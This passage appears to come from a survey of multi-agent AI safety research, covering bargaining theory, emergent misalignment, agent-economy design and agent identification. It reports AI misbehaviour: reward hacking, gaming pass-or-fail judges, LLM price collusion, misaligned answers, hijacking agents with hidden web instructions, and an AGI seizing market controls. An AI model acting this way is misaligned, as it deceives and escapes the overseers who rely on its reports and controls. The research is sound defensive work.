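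The assumption about bargaining harder is the weakest. The defence of it was that Bobbesia would gain nothing by punishing Aliceland for offering a fallback. Lukas Finnveden, a researcher who commented on the work, pointed out that the programs in the paper offer the fallback unconditionally, so Bobbesia can accept only settlements that favour it, knowing that failing to agree would now harm it much less. In an update to Macé and colleagues' post, one of the authors accepted that the argument was "pretty questionable" and sketched a repair, in which a program offers the fallback only to opponents who don't take advantage of it. The author was not very confident that the repair would work, and a revision in July 2026 toned down the post's claims about how plausible the assumptions are. The theorem still follows from its assumptions, but the center currently lacks a good argument that rational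 agents would satisfy them.

### Why an agent might refuse

In a 2026 post, the Center on Long-Term Risk names three obstacles that could make an agent expect to do better by staying out of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI): the incentive to demand more, signalling aggressiveness, and the problem of selecting among improvements. In the agenda, DiGiovanni explains how each might be overcome and where the explanation is incomplete.

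The incentive to demand more is the insurance problem from Costly War. An agent can protect itself by joining only if the other side makes the same demands it would have made had the agent stayed out, a condition DiGiovanni calls participation independence. This is hard to check because the agent must verify what its opponent would have done in a situation that never arose. Surrogate goals might be easier to check, since the opponent would only have to confirm that the goal had changed.

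Some researchers want a stricter condition, that an agent's demands be the same as if it had known from the start that the other side would not take part. In the example above, Aliceland could satisfy participation independence by demanding 60 whether or not Bobbesia joined, but it would fail the stricter test because it would have demanded only 40 had it known there would be no agreement. DiGiovanni has not settled whether the stricter condition is necessary. If it is, it matters a good deal whether an agent adopts a surrogate goal before it sets its demands. An agent that does so has something to lose from the threats its demands provoke, so it has no reason to inflate them, whereas one that knows its successor will absorb the threats can set its demands recklessly.

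An agent that refuses a softer fallback can seem readier to fight, and agents that accept one may fear that it will bargain harder against them. The proposed answer is to offer the fallback only to agents that don't bargain harder in response, so that doing so forfeits the benefit. This works if agents study one another's strategies in detail. But they may instead rely on a crude signal, such as whether an opponent uses SPIs at all, perhaps because they fear that looking more closely would itself make them exploitable. A holdout could then bargain harder against every agent that uses SPIs.

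The selection problem arises when both sides want an improvement but disagree on which one. Aliceland might agree only to a lottery weighted by its chance of winning the war, while Bobbesia insists on even odds. Announcing sets of acceptable outcomes guarantees both sides at least the floor, but they can still disagree about outcomes above it.

All of this assumes that agents commit at the same time. Unpublished work at the center suggests that the main argument still holds without that assumption, but DiGiovanni wants to check this more carefully, because an agent that moves first can announce its commitment to influence the others.

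### Testing models and persuading developers

DiGiovanni expects that advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without anyone's help. He argues for working on them now because early AI systems, or the people overseeing them, might rule out SPIs by accident, and even a small increase in the chance of avoiding a catastrophic war would be very valuable. The strength of this argument depends on how easily such accidents happen.

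His main example concerns developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs killed all humans, the surviving AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible, and thinks it would add very little risk of misalignment. That seems optimistic, because the exception would apply exactly when nobody could check whether the AI was using it honestly. Safety teams also have good reasons to keep such rules simple.

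The part of the agenda closest to ordinary AI safety research is a plan to test current models for behaviour and reasoning that would foreclose SPIs. DiGiovanni wants to find out whether models:

- recommend irreversible commitments that are incompatible with an SPI, including when a user asks for them;
- overlook SPIs in situations where they are clearly advisable;
- misjudge whether a proposal is an SPI even after reading the definition;
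- reject SPIs because they have misunderstood the other party's incentives;
- express confidence about questions that experts still dispute;
- make high-stakes decisions without looking into such options, despite having the time and tools to do so.

The tests would start as conversations, then move on to negotiations between agents that delegate to other agents, and then to existing simulations such as Welfare Diplomacy. The researchers would also check whether simply giving a model written material on SPIs improves its behaviour. A follow-up guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026), describes a starting workflow and gives a rough idea of what should count as unambiguously bad.

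Restricting the tests to clear mistakes is sensible, because a wider attempt to change how models bargain could have large and harmful side effects, but it also limits what the tests can detect. DiGiovanni expects clear failures in only a small fraction of high-stakes prompts and doesn't know how well results from current models will carry over to later ones. In informal use, the center has found that today's models are mostly poor at reasoning about SPIs, even when given plenty of background material. It is building a benchmark to learn which research tasks it can delegate to models as they improve.

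The center intends the results for technical staff at AI companies. It wants to give them a short case for keeping SPIs possible where doing so takes little effort, with historical parallels such as single combat, in which two champions fought in place of their armies. One easy measure would be to include good explanations of SPIs in training data. The theory has also drawn some interest outside the center. Nathaniel Sauerberg, a former summer fellow at the center, presented SPIs in March 2026 at a seminar in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* series.

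### Spite, and the turn to model personas

An SPI can help only if both sides dislike the fight. A spiteful agent will accept a loss in order to harm another. In Costly War, a country that valued each unit its rival lost more highly than a unit of its own would prefer war, where each side gets −50, to leaving the territory empty, where each gets 0. No agreement of the kind described above could satisfy it. Research on spite therefore deals with a case that the bargaining theory leaves out. Clifton, DiGiovanni and Samuel Martin similarly argued in a 2022 series of posts that conflict that is a loss by human standards might not be a loss to the AIs involved. In 2023, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examined how to make AIs less likely to be spiteful even if other efforts to align them fail.

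The center later studied whether ordinary training could produce spite. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, researchers first studied how a model's representation of goals early in training affects its later behaviour. They then investigated whether reinforcement learning (training by reward) on constant-sum games leads to spitefulness elsewhere. In a constant-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. An agent that wants to win and an agent that wants its opponent to lose will make the same moves, so both earn the same rewards. The center had not published these results when the review appeared, so the link between training and spite remains a plausible hypothesis.

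In February 2025, Taylor and Cook (2025) announced in *2025 Plans* that the Center on Long-Term Risk would put most of its research effort into one line of experiments on language models. The new focus, chosen from three candidates, was how models acquire "personas", meaning bundles of traits that tend to occur together. The other candidates were studying how models behave in long interactions with other agents, including negotiations, and developing AI assistants for strategy research. The center wanted a subject that outsiders could readily understand, that would build relationships with leading AI companies and the wider safety community, and in which it could become known as a leader by the end of the year.

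Two researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk, Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, co-wrote *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with Jan Betley, the lead author, and others. The team trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. The models then behaved badly on unrelated questions, for instance asserting that AI should enslave humans. A later version of the paper in *Nature* reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models. The effect disappeared when the training examples showed users asking for insecure code for a security class. The effect of training on the same code thus depended on what the code implied about its writer's character, which is the main reason to think in terms of personas.

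Tan, Warncke and colleagues then developed inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that openly asks for the unwanted trait and removes it afterwards. In one demonstration, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. When the researchers told the model during training that it always spoke Spanish, it later answered in English, but still in capitals. The researchers argue that the instruction makes the trait unsurprising, so training alters the model as a whole less. The center reports that Anthropic found the technique effective against reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of its success, and against the wider misbehaviour that follows from it. In 2026, the center's own researchers reported that prompts similar to the training instruction can still bring the trait back. Their remedy was to pair examples known to be safe with a variety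 of ordinary prompts during training. This worked even when those examples made up only 5% of the data, provided the researchers repeated them often enough.

The Center on Long-Term Risk says this work serves its original aim. The center regards malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially worrying for s-risks, and it now says it is targeting spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness. All three traits could make an agent more willing to carry out a threat. If emergent misalignment can produce such traits by accident, preventing it removes one possible cause of catastrophic conflict.

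But in practice the turn to personas moved the center's experiments away from interaction between agents. The persona studies described above train a single model and then question it, and some of the newer ones have little to do with conflict. In a 2026 study, researchers including Johannes Treutlein found that Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. Taylor and Cook's plans had suggested a closer link between personas and interaction. They noted that agents in long exchanges may draw one another far from the conditions of their safety training, which could reveal how stable their personas are. Having spiteful and ordinary models negotiate against each other in such exchanges would be the most direct way to show that persona research reduces conflict. For now, the center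 studies agents' preferences mainly through experiments, while its work on bargaining is mainly theoretical.

The center's staff changed along with its subject. Jesse Clifton, who wrote the 2020 agenda on conflict, stepped down as executive director in January 2025. Tristan Cook became managing director and Mia Taylor became research director, but Taylor left in August. Cook stayed, Warncke led the experimental work, and Tan joined after a summer fellowship. The center cut back its community building during the transition.

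For 2026, the center planned to hire one to three more experimental researchers for the persona work, a community coordinator, and a researcher to study when its own interventions might backfire. It also intended to turn its draft policies on SPIs into specific requests to AI companies. DiGiovanni has since published plans for the SPI agenda in 2027. He is still collecting experts' comments on them and says he wouldn't be surprised if the priorities changed.

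## Google DeepMind's view that the agent economy must be designed for safety

Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin, Simon Osindero and colleagues at Google DeepMind focus on the markets where AI agents will interact, whereas the Center on Long-Term Risk tries to change agents' preferences and how they bargain. The DeepMind researchers want market rules in place before agents start trading, because trading will often be too fast for people to supervise.

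In September 2025 the team published *Virtual Agent Economies*, which calls these linked markets a "sandbox economy". The term includes economies that are fully open to the human economy, although engineers normally use "sandbox" for a sealed space in which to test software. The team classifies agent economies by origin, which may be spontaneous or designed, and by permeability, the extent to which events inside them affect the human economy and the reverse. The paper does not give an example of every combination, so some of the examples below are not from the paper.

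| | Permeable | Impermeable |
|---|---|---|
| **Spontaneous** | Personal assistants bid against one another for holiday rentals with their users' money | Agents swap computing credits because they can't easily do business with people |
| **Intentional** | Agents manage a university campus's energy grid in a supervised pilot | Agents trade with play money in a closed test market |

The team thinks the world is heading for an agent economy that is unplanned and permeable, meaning open to the human economy. Companies are deploying agents for their own reasons, and shared protocols such as Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol let those agents connect to one another and to outside tools. An agent economy can therefore appear without anyone deciding to create it, but closing it off would require many parties to decide to do so at once. A company that kept its own agents in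 a sealed market would lose business to those that didn't, and a crash among other companies' agents could still hurt it. In a permeable economy, a failure like the 2010 flash crash could spread to ordinary businesses and households. The team suggests that the most significant challenge may be the loss of human jobs to agents, which could widen inequality.

### Auctions, missions and credentials

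To share scarce resources fairly, the team borrows an auction from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user receives the same amount of a virtual currency, and their agents bid for things like computing power, datasets and priority in a queue. The outcome should pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that no user would rather have another's purchases and leftover currency than their own. Suppose Ana and Ben start with 100 credits each. Ana's agent pays 60 for a fast computing slot, and Ben's pays 30 for a dataset. The auction passes if Ana would rather keep the slot and 40 credits, and Ben would rather keep the dataset and 70. Agents could also sell concessions to each other. If two assistants are trying to book the same holiday rental, one could give way in return for credits and spend them on something its user cares about more.

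The team concedes that equal budgets won't produce equal results if one agent is a better bidder. People without agents would also need another way to make their preferences count. Budgets would stop being equal if users could freely buy credits with ordinary money. The team wants regulators to control the exchange between credits and money, so the scheme's fairness depends on keeping the economy at least partly closed. The paper cites early studies in which auctions with a self-contained currency worked well, provided the agents could judge how a concession now would affect them later.

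A "mission economy" would direct agents towards a publicly chosen goal, such as reducing plastic pollution. The economist Mariana Mazzucato proposed the idea for human economies. In the version for agents, the market pays for progress towards the goal, and smart contracts (programs that release a payment once its conditions are met) check the results. If one agent answers a request with help from a second, which relied on a third, each earns a share of the credit based on how useful its part was.

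*Virtual Agent Economies* also discusses objections to mission economies from Kirchherr and colleagues, who argued in 2023 that missions, among other things, oversimplify contested problems, rely too much on governments, pick winners and can damage other goals. The DeepMind team replies that missions should reward outcomes without favouring particular institutions or industries. It also conjectures that agents may be easier to steer than people, whose motives are more complex. That is doubtful if agents learn to collect the reward without doing the work, a risk the paper also raises.

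Both schemes need a basis for trust between agents that have never dealt with each other. The team proposes giving each agent a lasting digital identifier and credentials that other agents can check. For example, a marketplace could sign a statement that a seller's agent has completed its past sales. A buyer's agent could verify the signature and would then have to trust only the marketplace. Checks that each account belongs to a different person would stop anyone from claiming many budgets under false names. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would let an agent show that it can afford a purchase without disclosing its budget.

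### The patchwork AGI hypothesis

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, published three months later, Tomašev and colleagues applied these ideas to the larger risk from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that can do any task people routinely do. Most safety methods assume that one developer will build AGI as a single system and can test it before release. According to the patchwork AGI hypothesis, general intelligence may instead appear first in a network of narrower agents that pass work to one another.

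Google DeepMind argues that the most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper agents that are good enough, and developers produce specialized ones to meet the demand. Shared protocols then let agents with different skills find and hire one another. In the paper's example, one agent coordinates a financial report, a second finds the company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth analyses them. Eventually the network could do almost anything a person can, although no single agent in it could. It would have formed without anyone setting out to build it, so no one would have tested it as a whole.

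That example is out of date, because a single agent with search and coding tools can now do all four jobs. The paper also reports that most models could not complete software tasks that take people more than about three hours. By late 2026, leading models often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single models become more general, AGI becomes more likely to arrive as a single system, which is the form existing safety methods assume. The argument about cost holds up better, since even a very capable model may be too expensive for routine work. Tomašev and colleagues also say their framework would be useful if several separate AGIs interacted, so it doesn't depend entirely on the hypothesis.

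A patchwork AGI might have no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members could solve alone, across many kinds of work. Another sign would be what they call an "intelligence core", a stable cluster of agents that exchange a great deal of information. The change could happen gradually, or suddenly with a better orchestrator, the program that divides a job and assigns the parts. People might also be part of the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the goals.

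### One transaction through four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* proposes four layers of defence: market design, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring and oversight, and outside regulation. These would apply, for example, when a retailer's purchasing agent hires another company's agent to report on the finances of three packaging suppliers.

1. **Entry.** Both agents must meet the minimum standards. They hold certificates of resistance to attack, run inside their own restricted environments and have a reliable means for overseers to stop them. This layer is ordinary safety work on individual models, the main subject of the company's April 2025 safety plan. The market adds an unforgeable identifier that links each agent to its legal owner. The second agent has registered as a data analyst, so it can query certain databases but can't make payments.
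2. **Contract.** The retailer's agent commits the fee to a smart contract that also limits which data the analyst may use and how much computing. If the job is important enough, the analyst deposits a bond. A tiny tax on each interaction discourages agents from bombarding one another with offers.
3. **Work.** The analyst collects company filings through approved gateways, which screen them for hostile instructions. If it saves notes in a shared database, it pays a fee that rises with the amount of duplication. Duplicates make searches slower and less accurate for everyone else, and the fee makes the analyst bear that cost.
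4. **Delivery.** An AI judge compares the report with the contract and returns a verdict of pass or fail. A pass releases the fee. If an independent AI overseer finds that the analyst was malicious or negligent, the analyst loses its bond. A tamper-proof log records each decision.
5. **Oversight.** Monitoring systems look for signs of trouble across the market, and circuit breakers slow or halt trading if activity rises abnormally. A person approves any order that the retailer's agent wants to place on the strength of the report.
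6. **After a failure.** Investigators use the logs to trace the cause. The law may hold a group of agents liable as a single body, much as it does a corporation. Insurance compensates the victims, and riskier agents pay higher premiums.

Other measures would protect the market as a whole. Barriers between sub-markets would make it harder for agents to combine dangerous abilities, and automatic quotas would restrain any agent that suddenly gained skill or resources. In an emergency, overseers could disable tools that let agents modify themselves. Tomašev and colleagues also want limits on how much computing power one group of agents can accumulate, and international standards so that no country becomes a haven for unsafe agents.

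They don't expect any single measure to be enough, and their approach depends on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons. If each of four layers independently missed one attack in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four, but if all four had the same weakness, the figure could be close to one in ten. This could well happen, because the agents, judges and monitors might all run on the same few models. The paper says independent bodies should provide the AI judges, but that would help much less if those bodies used the same models.

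The market would also need a central authority to run its directory and enforce its rules. Whoever controlled that authority could disable the protections or use them as a weapon, and Tomašev and colleagues say a patchwork AGI could take control of it. They write that the governors must remain accountable and incorruptible, but offer no specific way to ensure this.

### Hostile content and careless delegation

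The screening in step 3 deals with a threat that the team examined more closely in *AI Agent Traps* in March 2026. Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues describe web pages and other digital content designed to mislead or hijack a visiting agent. They compare these traps to altered road signs that confuse a self-driving car, since the attacker changes the surroundings rather than the machine. They sort traps into six classes by target: an agent's perception, its reasoning, its memory and learning, its actions, the interaction between agents, and the person supervising.

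There is good evidence that traps work on single agents. Franklin and colleagues cite a test by Verma and Yadav on 280 web pages, in which hidden instructions changed models' summaries in 15–29% of cases, depending on the model. In a test by Evtimov and colleagues, planted text partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios, although the attackers achieved their full aims much less often. Franklin and colleagues describe traps for groups of agents and for human supervisors as more theoretical. Franklin was less cautious on X, where he wrote that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type had a documented proof of concept, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps*. The two statements are compatible, but a proof of concept is little evidence of how an attack would spread through a large market.

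Traps are also a problem for the team's other proposals. Hostile text could mislead the analyst and, if the analyst copied it into its report, the AI judge too. A website that recognizes a visitor as an agent can show it content that people never see, and Franklin and colleagues warn that requiring agents to identify themselves would make this easier. An identifier that only trading partners and regulators could read might reduce the danger.

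Instructions can also go wrong without an attacker. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) borrows the term "zone of indifference" from management theory, where it means the range of orders a subordinate carries out without question. For current agents, that range includes almost any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule. Suppose the retailer needs food-safe packaging, but its agent asks a second agent only for the cheapest boxes, and the second passes the request to a third. Each does as it is told, and the mistake reaches the supplier. The paper calls for "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that agents should notice when a permitted request is ambiguous and query it or ask a person.

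How much checking is worthwhile depends on the task. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so an agent could safely delegate one to an unknown agent. Open-ended research is harder to check and needs a trusted agent or expensive supervision. Irreversible tasks, such as sending an email, need stricter controls than reversible ones, such as drafting it. An agent could also do the job itself or give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it knows. For some high-stakes work, checking an AI may cost so much that employing a person would be cheaper.

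### Whether market rules restrain agents that collude

None of these papers tests its proposals, though researchers elsewhere have tested a few of the mechanisms. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures in *Distributional AGI Safety* are not yet fully developed. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which announced a joint funding call of up to $10 million, says the field lacks tools to predict, measure and monitor sudden changes in collective behaviour.

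Collusion is hard to prevent with market rules because pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues propose searching transaction records for suspicious patterns and making colluders forfeit their bonds. They also propose keeping some of the thresholds for intervention secret so that agents can't stay just below them.

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a related system. In each run, language models controlled two firms that sold the same two products and repeatedly chose how much of each to make. The firms could collude by dividing the market so that each specialized in one product. The researchers tested six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 90 trials under each of three regimes. The first had no rules, and the second added a written ban on collusion to the models'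 instructions. In the third, an automated system monitored public market data and gave offenders a warning, then a fine, then a suspension, with ways to return to good standing.

Enforcement reduced the share of runs with severe collusion from 50% to 5.6%. On a scale from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), the average fell from 3.1 to 1.8. The written ban produced no reliable improvement. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the difference with a condition for deterrence:

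*pS ≥ Δπ*

Here *Δπ* is the extra profit per round from colluding, *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and *S* is the expected cost of that sanction. If colluding adds 100 in profit per round and *p* is one in four, *S* must be at least 400. A written ban with no penalty has an *S* of zero, so under this condition it can't deter profitable collusion. With DeepMind's bonds, *S* can't exceed the bond's value if losing the bond is the only penalty, so the bond must be large wherever collusion is profitable and hard to detect. Small firms might be unable to afford it.

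The result is encouraging, but the system punished the same signs of market division that the researchers used to measure collusion, so the firms could have switched to a form of collusion that neither the system nor the researchers would detect. The average of 1.8 is also close to 2, which the researchers label "moderate". The market had only two firms, and their output was public. In a large market with many anonymous sellers, *p* would probably be much lower.

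Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind would withhold details of the oversight system from agents, whereas Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in their experiment, published the rules and told each firm its status every round. Hidden triggers are harder to game, but a penalty can't deter an agent that doesn't know about it. A sensible compromise would be to publish the penalties and keep some of the detection methods secret, though the experiment didn't test this.

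Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*, that individually aligned agents can drift into collusion that single-agent audits don't reveal. If so, the certificates that DeepMind's agents need to enter the market would offer little protection against collusion, and the market's rules would have to provide most of it.

Badly chosen rules can do more harm than good. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) simulated small markets of honest and dishonest agents under taxes, audits, circuit breakers and other controls. Strict rules cut total welfare by more than 40% without making the accepted transactions any safer. The strict scenario also had different payoffs and more dishonest agents than the baseline, so the rules may not account for the whole loss.

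The researchers also tested a charge for harm to outsiders, like DeepMind's fee for duplicated data. Each transaction in the simulation has a probability of being beneficial. In the baseline settings, the two parties together gain 2 from a beneficial transaction, while in a harmful one they lose 1 and outsiders lose 2. If the probability is 0.6, the parties' expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, and outsiders' expected loss is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8. As the researchers raised the charge, total welfare fell from +262 to −67, but the transactions became no less harmful.

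This is weaker evidence against such charges than it looks. The agents followed fixed scripts, so the charge took their money without changing what they did. At its highest setting, the formula also appears to charge each party for the full harm, which would turn the gain of 0.8 in the example into a loss of 0.8. When Aiersilan and Savitt combined the charge with adaptive rules for accepting transactions, harm fell and welfare rose.

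Aiersilan and Savitt raise a more direct problem for DeepMind's AI judges. They describe an agent that kept cutting its costs, and the quality of its work with them, while still passing every pass-or-fail test. A smart contract that pays out on a pass would have the same weakness. Aiersilan and Savitt would keep the estimated probability that a piece of work is good instead of reducing it to a pass or fail.

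### Whether the economy could stay closed

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, the DeepMind team calls a completely sealed economy useless, because agents have to affect the outside world to be worth anything. This creates what Tomašev and colleagues call the "leakage problem", in which each useful connection is also a route by which harm can escape. They favour monitored connections that start with narrow uses, and human approval of actions with real consequences. They admit that a capable system might manipulate the people who give approval, or send them more requests than they could check.

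Even partial barriers would require safety checks that take time and computing power, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that certified agents could charge higher prices. That might work where the buyer bears the risk. A retailer has good reason to pay more for an agent that is hard to trick, but little reason to pay more for one that is less likely to contribute to a market crash. Governments would probably have to require that second kind of protection by law, and *Virtual Agent Economies* suggests they could go as far as outlawing transactions with unregistered agents.

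The team's recommendations on open standards conflict. *Virtual Agent Economies* calls for open standards that would let any agent deal with any other, to prevent a few companies from creating closed systems. *Distributional AGI Safety* warns that if standards make it almost effortless to connect agents, adoption could outpace the safety infrastructure. Standards could include safety requirements from the start, but Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol were already in use when the team wrote these papers.

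Commercial incentives so far favour connecting agents to one another. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect agents to transact directly in digital marketplaces while companies compete to design, deploy and make money from them. Google is one of those companies, and it made agents a centrepiece of its I/O conference in May 2026, as Heaven pointed out in *Google DeepMind is worried about what happens when millions of agents*. A month later, Rohin Shah, who directs Google DeepMind's research on AGI safety and alignment, said that agents which take instructions from other agents create a new class of risk.

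Google has started to apply some of the research. In *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) turned the delegation paper into four principles for Google Cloud's business customers. They advise customers to divide work into parts that they can verify, match each task to the cheapest model that can do it reliably, give each agent only the permissions it needs, and have agents question ambiguous requests. These principles help the customer who adopts them, but they don't include the market-wide measures in *Distributional AGI Safety*, such as circuit breakers, charges for harm to others, or limits on what agents can connect to.

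## Governance institutes' case for identifying and tracking agents

A company that receives an order from a stranger's agent needs to know who sent the agent, what it is allowed to buy and whom to contact if something goes wrong. Google's four principles, which help a company manage its own agents, don't provide this information. Researchers at governance institutes think shared systems outside the models could supply it. They argue that these systems could manage much of the risk even where nobody can inspect or retrain the agents.

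*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, the 2025 paper by Alan Chan of GovAI and colleagues, compares agent infrastructure to the traffic lights, roundabouts and speed cameras that make roads safer. The paper treats better-trained models as a complement to this infrastructure, much as driver training complements road safety measures. A road authority can put up traffic lights without retraining drivers, and a bank or marketplace could likewise set conditions for agents whose developers it has no influence over.

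GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists agent governance among the institute's main lines of research. Its researchers developed the idea of agent infrastructure and studied what part governments should play in providing it, how Article 50 of the EU's AI Act may require labels on agents' activity, and how to analyse incidents involving agents. In April 2025, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *AI Agent Governance*, a field guide by Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz. The guide cites research in which agents cost around a thirtieth of a typical human wage on tasks that both do well. At that price, companies have a strong reason to use agents even if no one is ready to govern them.

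### From visibility to infrastructure

Chan and colleagues began with "visibility", meaning information about where, how and by whom agents are used. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), they assessed three ways to get this information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier could also accompany an agent's use of outside services, such as making a payment, while a watermark marks only the text, images or audio that a model produces. Each measure can collect more or less data, and the paper discussed what the measures would mean for privacy and the concentration of power.

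*Governing AI Agents* (2025) makes the legal case for visibility. Developers can design agents to record everything they do, which in some ways makes an agent easier to inspect than a human employee. But agents work too fast and on too large a scale for ordinary monitoring, and the models inside them are still opaque.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent ID that combines a unique code with "attributes", meaning any information that helps others decide how to deal with the agent. The ID refers to an instance, roughly one user's session with a system, because two copies of the same model can behave differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. Similarly, an aircraft's tail number identifies one particular Boeing 747 and links it to its maintenance record.

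Websites can already block a misbehaving agent by cancelling its access token, but the agent can then continue on other sites. If every service saw the same ID, the company running the agent would receive several complaints about one instance and could shut it down. Chan and colleagues conceded that in some cases IDs might only save time. In their example of an agent that makes scam phone calls, police could probably trace the culprit through internet addresses anyway. They recommended limited experiments in settings such as large financial transactions, and said services should still admit agents without IDs.

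By January 2025 the ID had become one of nine tools in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which groups them by three functions.

| Function | Tool | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions | Identity binding | Link an agent or its actions to a person or company |
| | Certification | Let others check claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use |
| | Agent IDs | Identify a running agent and carry its certificates |
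| Shape interactions | Agent channels | Keep agents' traffic to a service apart from people's |
| | Oversight layers | Flag doubtful actions so that someone can step in |
| | Communication protocols | Let agents exchange messages and negotiate |
| | Commitment devices | Enforce agreements, for instance by holding payment in escrow |
| Detect and remedy harm | Incident reporting | Collect and respond to reports from people and agents |
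| | Rollbacks | Cancel or undo an agent's actions |

A company benefits from oversight layers and rollbacks even if nobody else adopts them, whereas an ID is of little use until other parties recognize it. The paper suggests that organizations with few resources might start with tools they can use alone, but it doesn't rank the nine tools. Some would create risks of their own. A commitment device could lock in a promise that an agent made because it misunderstood its user, and a protocol that lets agents broadcast warnings could also carry spam or malicious instructions.

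### Tracing a bad purchase

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes a procurement agent with permission to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware. It negotiates with a seller's agent in an online marketplace for several days. Partway through, its manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The procurement agent checked the limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000.

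Suppose the price is $18,000, the seller ships at once and the buyer refuses to pay. The seller needs to know whose agent placed the order and whether the agent had the authority to do so. Under Chan and colleagues' proposals, the agent's ID might contain the following.

| Part of the ID | In this case | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code for the system and another for this instance | Anyone dealing with the agent |
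| System card | The developer's account of the system and its tests | Anyone dealing with the agent |
| Certificate | "May spend up to $20,000", with the date of issue | The seller and the marketplace |
| Incident history | Earlier complaints about the system | The seller and the marketplace |
| Related agents | IDs of any agents that created this one, or that it created | Investigators |
| Principal | A sealed link to the buying company | Investigators, on request |

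The seller's software checks the agent's ID before accepting the order. Chan and colleagues identify three attacks this check must withstand. Someone could alter the ID in transit, forge one in a trusted issuer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Ordinary web encryption protects against alteration, and a digital signature protects against forgery. The issuer can also bind the ID cryptographically to the agent's messages to stop an impostor from using it.

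In this case the ID passes every check, but the purchase is still a mistake because the spending limit on the certificate is out of date. Stale information is a realistic problem, since as of April 2024 OpenAI had not updated GPT-4's system card since the original release, despite releasing new versions of the model. Reid and colleagues propose that an agent confirm its authority again at each important step, which would have caught the error.

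A valid ID also shows only who is responsible for an agent, and an agent with a well-known owner can still behave badly. Certificates are meant to fill this gap, but *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives a discouraging precedent. The company TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites, often without checking their policies. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, which suggests that the worst sites had the most to gain from buying it. The paper proposes oversight of certifiers, and certificates that cover only what somebody can feasibly verify. This limit is sensible, but it excludes much of what a counterparty would most like to know, such as whether an agent will ever break a safety rule.

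Both companies should have logged their agents' messages, permissions and decisions. The buyer's log would show a single check of the spending limit, and the seller's would show when its agent accepted the order. Reid and colleagues want each company to sign its part of the record, and want a shared identity system that lets an investigator combine the parts. Signing commits a company to one version of events, so that it can't quietly change its account later, but it doesn't prove that the events happened.

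Records can also fail because some are missing, or because a complete log is too long for anyone to find the decisive step. Sometimes no single step is decisive, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. Better logs would solve the hardware dispute, but they would be much less useful against sellers whose agents had gradually settled on high prices without communicating.

Logs and IDs also create a surveillance problem. Chan and colleagues compare an ID to a cookie that follows someone from one website to another. A personal assistant that ran for years under one ID could reveal a great deal about its user to advertisers, political campaigns or a government. Attackers could also use IDs to learn which agents are worth hijacking and which websites they visit. A trusted intermediary could hold the user's identity and disclose it only when there is good reason, as internet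 providers sometimes do in criminal investigations. The intermediary could also confirm that a real person is responsible without naming them. That would protect users from most of the parties their agents meet, but not from a breach of the intermediary's database or a government that abuses its access. Limiting IDs to high-stakes transactions seems a better safeguard, because it would leave less data to leak or seize.

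To find the principal, the marketplace asks the intermediary to unseal the link to the buyer. This fails if several people shared the account the agent was using, if the agent served several people and nobody recorded which of them made the request, or if the buyer lent its ID to someone else. Fraud is possible on a much larger scale where IDs are easy to obtain. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could find only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly one for every 88.

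Tracing matters for deterrence as well as compensation. Under Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' condition for deterring collusion, half the penalty would be enough if reliable IDs raised the chance of a sanction from one in four to one in two. But sanctions do little to deter an agent that can discard its ID and return with a new one, so the link to a person or company matters more for deterrence than the ID itself.

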